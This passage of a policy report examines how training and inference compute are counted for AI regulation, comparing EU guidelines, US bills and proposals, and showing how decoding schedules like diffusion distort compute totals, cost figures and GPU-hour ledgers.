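| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, substantial modifications | Under, however generation counts |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | 10^25 training FLOP, plus a revenue or spending condition | Not defined | Over if generation counts, under at 3.0 × 10^24 if it doesn't |

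### Seven accounting principles

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for thresholds that developers can't easily game. The paper was written before the EU finalized its guidelines, but the table compares the proposed rules with the final text.

| Principle | EU guidelines |
|---|---|
| 1. Count all the cost and compute that a project spends before the final system exists | Similar general rule for compute, with exclusions for teacher training, auxiliary models and failed experiments |
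| 2. Leave out open resources that already existed | Leave out generation of public synthetic data |
| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Leave out evaluations and red-teaming, but count all compute that updates the model, even for safety |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | Allow any method accurate to within 30% |
| 5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check | Require a description of the method and documented assumptions |
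| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Compute threshold only, though the Commission can designate other models |
| 7. Update thresholds and standards regularly | The Commission can adjust the threshold and revises the guidelines when necessary |

The first principle is the most relevant to decoding. Casper and colleagues want to count every operation that the hardware performs, even if it was not theoretically necessary. Their example is multiplication by zero, which is common in training and which processors perform even though the result is known in advance. By the same reasoning, the count would include rejected drafts and every denoising step.

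It would also close what Casper and colleagues call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a powerful teacher model, uses its outputs to train a second model with much less compute, and reports only the second run. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used as a teacher. They credit the Commission's draft with counting teacher models. The final guidelines exclude the teacher's training, so the loophole is at least partly open, but the compute used to generate the data with the teacher still counts if the data are private.

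The researchers partly anticipate the problem with public data. They would leave out open resources because records of how they were made are often poor and anyone can already use them. But they suggest counting resources that the developer released recently, for example in the six months before development began. With that exception, a developer could not remove its 5 trillion tokens from the total by publishing them just before training.

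Their reason for separate cost and compute thresholds also involves generated text. Generating text with a model is cheaper than paying people to write it, but it takes a lot of compute, and human writing takes none. The decoding schedule can make cost an even worse guide to compute. At the prices used earlier, generating 5 trillion tokens with DiffusionGemma, one request at a time, would cost about $4 million in diffusion mode and $28 million in autoregressive mode, although diffusion mode does more than 14 times as much arithmetic.

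Under the principles, meeting either threshold would trigger the rules. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties and Anthropic's framework apply only to developers that meet both a compute condition and a financial one. This protects small companies, but it also lets a developer escape the rules with a low figure on either measure.

Strict accounting also has disadvantages, and Casper and colleagues mention the regulatory burden and the security risk of giving officials sensitive details. They accept that some cases will remain ambiguous, such as basic research that benefits several models, and rely on itemised reports to show how developers decide them. For generated text, such a report could list each dataset with its token count, the number of positions processed and the share discarded.

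### Whether more operations mean a more capable model

The case for a compute threshold depends on compute being a good guide to capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Developers used to get most of a model's abilities from one large pre-training run, and published scaling laws related its compute to performance. Now developers also use synthetic data, longer reasoning at the time of use, and self-play, in which a model improves by practising against itself or on problems it sets. Self-play consists largely of inference. The researchers also conclude that the Act's term "cumulative" compute is hard to measure.

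Decoding schedules add to this doubt. In the example, the diffusion text takes 13 times as many operations as the autoregressive text, but nothing suggests it would be better training data. DiffusionGemma scored lower in diffusion mode than in autoregressive mode on all six benchmarks compared earlier. Exact speculative decoding leaves the distribution of the text unchanged, so the extra operations can't make the text more useful. A full count would therefore place two equally capable models on different sides of the threshold.

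One remedy would be to count every generated token as if the model had written it autoregressively. This count would be easy to calculate and wouldn't depend on the decoding schedule, but it would leave out operations that improve the text. A decoder that explores four branches and keeps the best one may write better solutions than one that writes a single draft, but the rule would assign both the same compute for text of the same length. Developers could then move work inside the decoder, where it wouldn't count. A developer who generates 100 complete answers and keeps 10 would have to report all 100, while one whose decoder compares branches within each step would report only the text it kept.

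Erben and colleagues still prefer a compute threshold because developers can estimate compute before a model exists, outsiders can check it, and it rises with a developer's resources. They think other measures do worse on these criteria. They recommend counting compute by default, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria, and using the threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They also warn that companies have disclosed little about their newer training methods, and say their own advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

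A developer whose model crosses the threshold can also challenge the EU's presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The European Commission takes into account how far the total exceeds the threshold. A developer that crossed it only because of an inefficient decoder would have a good argument if it had recorded the output tokens and the positions processed separately. It would still have to meet its obligations while the Commission considered the case.

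## Accounting for inference after a model is deployed

None of the thresholds in the previous section counts the computation that a finished model uses to answer customers, unless the developer later trains on the answers. A model can therefore use far more computation after release than during training without reaching any legal threshold. A rule covering this inference would need to specify a unit of measurement and whether to total the inference for each answer, customer, company or something else. The decoding schedule distorts the totals much more for some combinations of these choices than for others.

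### How inference weakens a training threshold

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that extra inference can lift a model trained below a threshold to the level of models above it. Earlier studies suggested that ten times as much inference often improves a model's performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. From this, Ord derives a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

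effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. By the same rule, it would need about 27 times the usual inference to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

Ord warns against relying too much on the formula, because extra inference helps much more with some tasks than with others, and many methods reach a plateau where more compute adds nothing. But developers are raising these plateaus quickly. Ord's example is OpenAI's o3, which made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Users can also save the extra compute for a few important tasks, which makes very large multiples affordable.

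The formula assumes that extra inference goes into longer reasoning or more attempts. Switching DiffusionGemma from autoregressive to diffusion mode multiplies its operations by about 14. Under the formula, that increase would be equivalent to six times as much training, but the model's scores fall. The formula therefore makes sense only if the decoding schedule stays the same.

Current rules pick out models that could be dangerous, whoever uses them, but if the legal threshold counted inference, the same model could be under it for one user and over it for another. Ord considers a two-tier rule that would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, as well as models above a lower limit, such as 10^24, whose later training lets them benefit from long inference. This rule would still depend on the model rather than the user, but Ord concedes that it would be more complex and have fewer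 clear boundaries. The lower limit would also become the effective threshold if most new models are trained to reason at length.

Training thresholds can still be useful despite these problems. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them as a first filter. It argues that new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators can require tests of those models and leave smaller developers alone. The test results then inform the decision about release. If a generation of models turns out to be harmless, regulators can raise the threshold.

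Such a filter can miss some models, as Ord shows, but that is no reason to stop testing the ones it catches. Ord was also writing when reports suggested that pre-training had stalled at about the level of GPT-4. The estimate of 10^27 FLOP for today's leading models suggests that training compute still distinguishes them from other models.

### What the threshold could apply to

The table lists five possible objects. The figures for schedule changes come from the DiffusionGemma measurements and the agent example in earlier sections.

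| Object | What someone can measure | What a change of schedule or caching can do |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Output tokens, or operations if the operator logs the passes | Raise operations about 14-fold for the same number of tokens |
| One task | Tokens and model calls, recorded by the agent software | Cut the positions processed about 50-fold through caching, with the same token count |
| One customer | Chip-hours rented or tokens billed | Cut chip-hours sevenfold for the same number of tokens |
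| One model | Tokens or operations summed over all the operator's servers | Change the total whenever servers switch modes |
| One company over a period | GPU-hours | Lower GPU-hours while raising operations |

A limit on each answer would most closely match Ord's concern, since very long reasoning can improve a weaker model's performance. But a limit measured in operations could restrict the wrong system. With a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, DiffusionGemma uses about 37 trillion FLOP in autoregressive mode and 160 trillion in diffusion mode. A threshold of 100 trillion would apply only to diffusion, the mode with the lower benchmark scores. A limit measured in tokens would treat both modes the same, but it would miss a decoder that searches through many candidates and delivers only one.

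Agents do much of their work over hundreds of calls, so a limit on a whole task would capture more of it. But it is hard to decide where a task begins and ends. The company running the agent software may know this, while the company running the model sees only a series of requests. Compute use also varies widely between runs of the same task, so an operator couldn't reliably predict whether a run would cross the limit.

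Customers are easier to define, because suppliers already identify and bill them. The United States recently adopted a threshold of this kind for export control. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The decoding schedule can't change this hardware count, but it can change how many tokens the hardware generates per second. At one request per GPU, 760 H100s running DiffusionGemma would generate about 155,000 tokens per second in autoregressive mode and 1.1 million in diffusion mode.

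A model's total inference compute after deployment mostly reflects how widely people use it. A popular model that gives short answers could exceed the threshold while a more capable one with a few demanding users stayed below it. For models with downloadable weights, nobody can calculate the total, because copies run on machines that don't report usage to the developer.

Compute can also move from one model to another. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives an example from reinforcement learning. In August, the company restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments after early evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Under a limit on one model, this would have counted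 as a large reduction, even though the company's total fell by only about 2%.

A company's total inference compute over a period can be measured without deciding where one answer, task or model ends and the next begins. It is also the easiest of the five to check against other records, such as hardware purchases and rental bills. But it measures the size of a business, which is a poor guide to what any one system can do. Company totals are therefore better suited to regular reporting, or to limits on how companies divide their compute, than to identifying dangerous models.

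### What suppliers already record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three sets of rules with training thresholds: the EU AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice. None of the three addresses inference, although the European Commission's guidelines count inference that generates private training data as part of training. Like Transformer, Ansari would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen and add other measures after deployment.

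The paper rates 20 possible measures for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one large supplier already uses in production, two need a few years of integration work, two need more research and one is speculative. A second rater assessed seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. The ratings describe whether the basic technology exists, not whether a regulator could trust the results. Ansari finds the measures much weaker when the operator doesn't cooperate.

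Token counting is among the 15. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all provide usage records for each request, which can list cached input and reasoning tokens separately. Energy use per request is the speculative one, because no supplier in the review reports it. Ansari also considered accounting for the draft models in speculative decoding, but dropped it because it had at most one academic source and no commercial product.

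The fields that Ansari lists include neither forward passes nor positions processed, so the same record could come from an answer generated at one position per token or at 13. This matters for any threshold set in operations. The record does let an analyst separate new input from cached input, which is often the bigger uncertainty for agents. A regulator could require suppliers to add the number of positions processed by the main model and by any drafter, but outsiders would need the models' parameter counts to convert these to operations.

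### Compute accounting by cloud providers

Companies that rent out chips have a different view of the same computation. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer uses on a particular cluster. The cloud provider doesn't need to see the customer's code or data. They describe two methods:

- The theoretical budget is the peak speed of the rented chips multiplied by the rental time, and usually by an assumed utilisation. Providers can calculate it from billing data, which customers can hardly alter.
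- The empirical budget uses measurements from the hardware, such as counters of the operations performed, memory traffic or power. Some providers already collect such data to maintain their systems.

Theoretical and empirical compute figures can differ widely for inference, and only the empirical figure changes with the decoding schedule. When an H100 runs DiffusionGemma for one request at a time, a theoretical budget based on the chip's 8-bit peak is a valid upper limit, but it is about 1,100 times too high in autoregressive mode and 10 times too high in diffusion mode.

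Heim and colleagues mainly want to detect large training runs. For inference, they suggest that compute indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. That holds for one model with a fixed decoding schedule, but a switch to diffusion would look like a huge expansion of the deployment even if the service delivered the same number of tokens.

Cloud accounting also requires providers to tell inference from training. In one study the paper cites, a classifier distinguished ten kinds of AI workload with 95% accuracy using hardware data alone. The researchers caution that real workloads are more varied, that customers may try to disguise them, and that a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake leads to a report to the government. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, so these accounts would typically list the company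 operating a chatbot or model interface as the customer, rather than its own customers.

### Company ledgers in GPU-hours

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies keep their own accounts of compute use, with the GPU-hour as the basic unit, and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. The summary is meant to show how much compute a company devotes to making its models more capable, so that a government could check whether the company is keeping to an agreed slowdown.

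Each workload gets an entry in a database with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for inference also record the model and the tokens, and entries for customer requests show whether the output feeds into training. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the workloads by purpose. In the example disclosure for a company that isn't slowing down, the shares are:

- 64% for capabilities research and development
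- 19% for serving customers, plus 2% for customer requests whose data the company later uses to improve its models
- 4% for classifiers that check for misuse
- 4% for research with minimal effect on capabilities
- 7% idle

In a second example, which shows a slowdown, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

Inference compute is classified by purpose, because the same computation can serve different purposes. Answering a customer counts as customer service, but producing the same answer through a coding agent that helps researchers build a better model counts as capabilities research. Generating text for training data also counts as capabilities research, as does work that improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases.

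To add up hours on different chips, the company converts them to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the conversion ratios. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines this unit by processing performance and describes it as most relevant to training, but also a strong proxy for inference. The choice of measure can matter a lot when inference is memory-bound. Suppose an older chip has a third of the H100's arithmetic speed and 60% of its memory bandwidth. Then 1,000 hours on it count as 333 H100-hours by arithmetic and 600 by bandwidth. If a company serves customers on older chips and does research on new ones, weighting by arithmetic rather than bandwidth makes the compute used to serve customers look smaller.

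No single ratio works for every chip. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that an operation can represent different amounts of work on different designs. Memory bandwidth doesn't work for every chip either, because most comparisons measure separate memory, and chips from Groq and Cerebras have memory built into the processor instead. Publishing raw hours for each chip type alongside the weighted total would let readers apply their own ratios.

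An independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong incentives to misreport. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. The main weaknesses are that the ledger may omit some computation and miscategorize some.

Outsiders can check a developer's total compute only roughly. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports leading developers' computing power in H100-equivalents, with research, training and inference combined. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from the company's power capacity, Nvidia's sales mix and the power each chip needs, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Such an estimate could expose a large gap in a company's ledger, but it can't show whether the company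 divided the hours correctly among those three uses.

Several proposals would use such accounts to set limits. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, on serving outside customers. Companies would also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, since serving customers could otherwise contribute to research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead favours a hard cap on a company's internal research compute and says taxing tokens has significant drawbacks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example to inference and new applications.

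### A change of schedule in the ledger

The following example shows how a change in decoding schedule appears in a GPU-hour ledger. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100-hours over two weeks. It uses 5,000 to answer customers with DiffusionGemma in autoregressive mode, one request at a time, and 4,000 for research, leaving 1,000 idle. It then switches customer service to diffusion mode and delivers the same number of tokens, 3.7 billion.

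The table uses measured speeds of 204 and 1,456 tokens per second and calculated compute of 8.9 and 129 billion FLOP per token. It leaves out the compute for reading prompts and assumes that research uses half of the GPU's 16-bit peak.

| Category | GPU-hours before | GPU-hours after | FLOP before | FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 5,000 | 700 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 4.7 × 10^20 |
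| Research | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^21 |
| Idle | 1,000 | 5,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 7.6 × 10^21 |

Customer service falls from 50% of the GPU-hours to 7%, but rises from 0.5% of the operations to 6%. Readers would conclude from the GPU-hours that the service had shrunk by 86%, or from the operations that it had grown 14-fold, but customers received the same number of tokens, probably of slightly lower quality.

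GPU-hours are the better unit for a rule about research. The switch frees 4,300 GPU-hours, and if the company used them all for research, it could run about twice as many experiments. A ledger in GPU-hours would show this as research rising from 40% to 83% of the total. A ledger in operations would obscure the cause, because it would show customer service using more compute just as capacity became available.

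If a minimum share of compute had to go to customers, however, the company could fall below it by becoming more efficient, and would then have to find more customers or leave chips idle. If the company reported output tokens and positions processed alongside GPU-hours, an auditor could tell a faster decoder from a loss of business.

The direction of the change depends on how many requests each GPU handles at once. In Google DeepMind's test, autoregressive decoding had the higher throughput above about 32 concurrent requests per GPU, so the same switch would probably raise both GPU-hours and operations at that load. The ledger should therefore include the typical batch size as well as the schedule.

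### Company usage at list prices

Companies have also begun to publish figures for their own use of AI. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at the prices outside customers pay, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. The September report in the same series put the mid-August median at just over $600 and the 90th percentile at just over $7,000. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, Emberson fitted trends to the company's data and found that use was doubling about once a month, somewhat faster than the 62% rise in October.

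Valuing AI use at list prices puts many models on a common scale and allows comparison with salaries. It also shows growth in use if the prices and the mix of models stay about the same. A fourfold rise in about two months is too large to be explained by a minor change in either. But multiplying the median by the number of researchers doesn't give the total, because the heaviest users consume about ten times the median.

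The figures are much less useful for measuring computation. At the $5 to $15 per million tokens quoted earlier for advanced models, $2,400 would buy between 160 and 480 million tokens, or more if many were cached input sold at a discount. If OpenAI halved its prices, the figure for the same use would fall by half, while a new decoding schedule that tripled the number of operations wouldn't affect the figure unless the price changed.

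OpenAI also reported agents' running time in its September report. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio shows how much agent work runs alongside the staff, but a faster decoder would lower it even if the agents completed the same tasks. A threshold on inference would require the company to publish the GPU-hours behind these figures, preferably with the number of positions processed.
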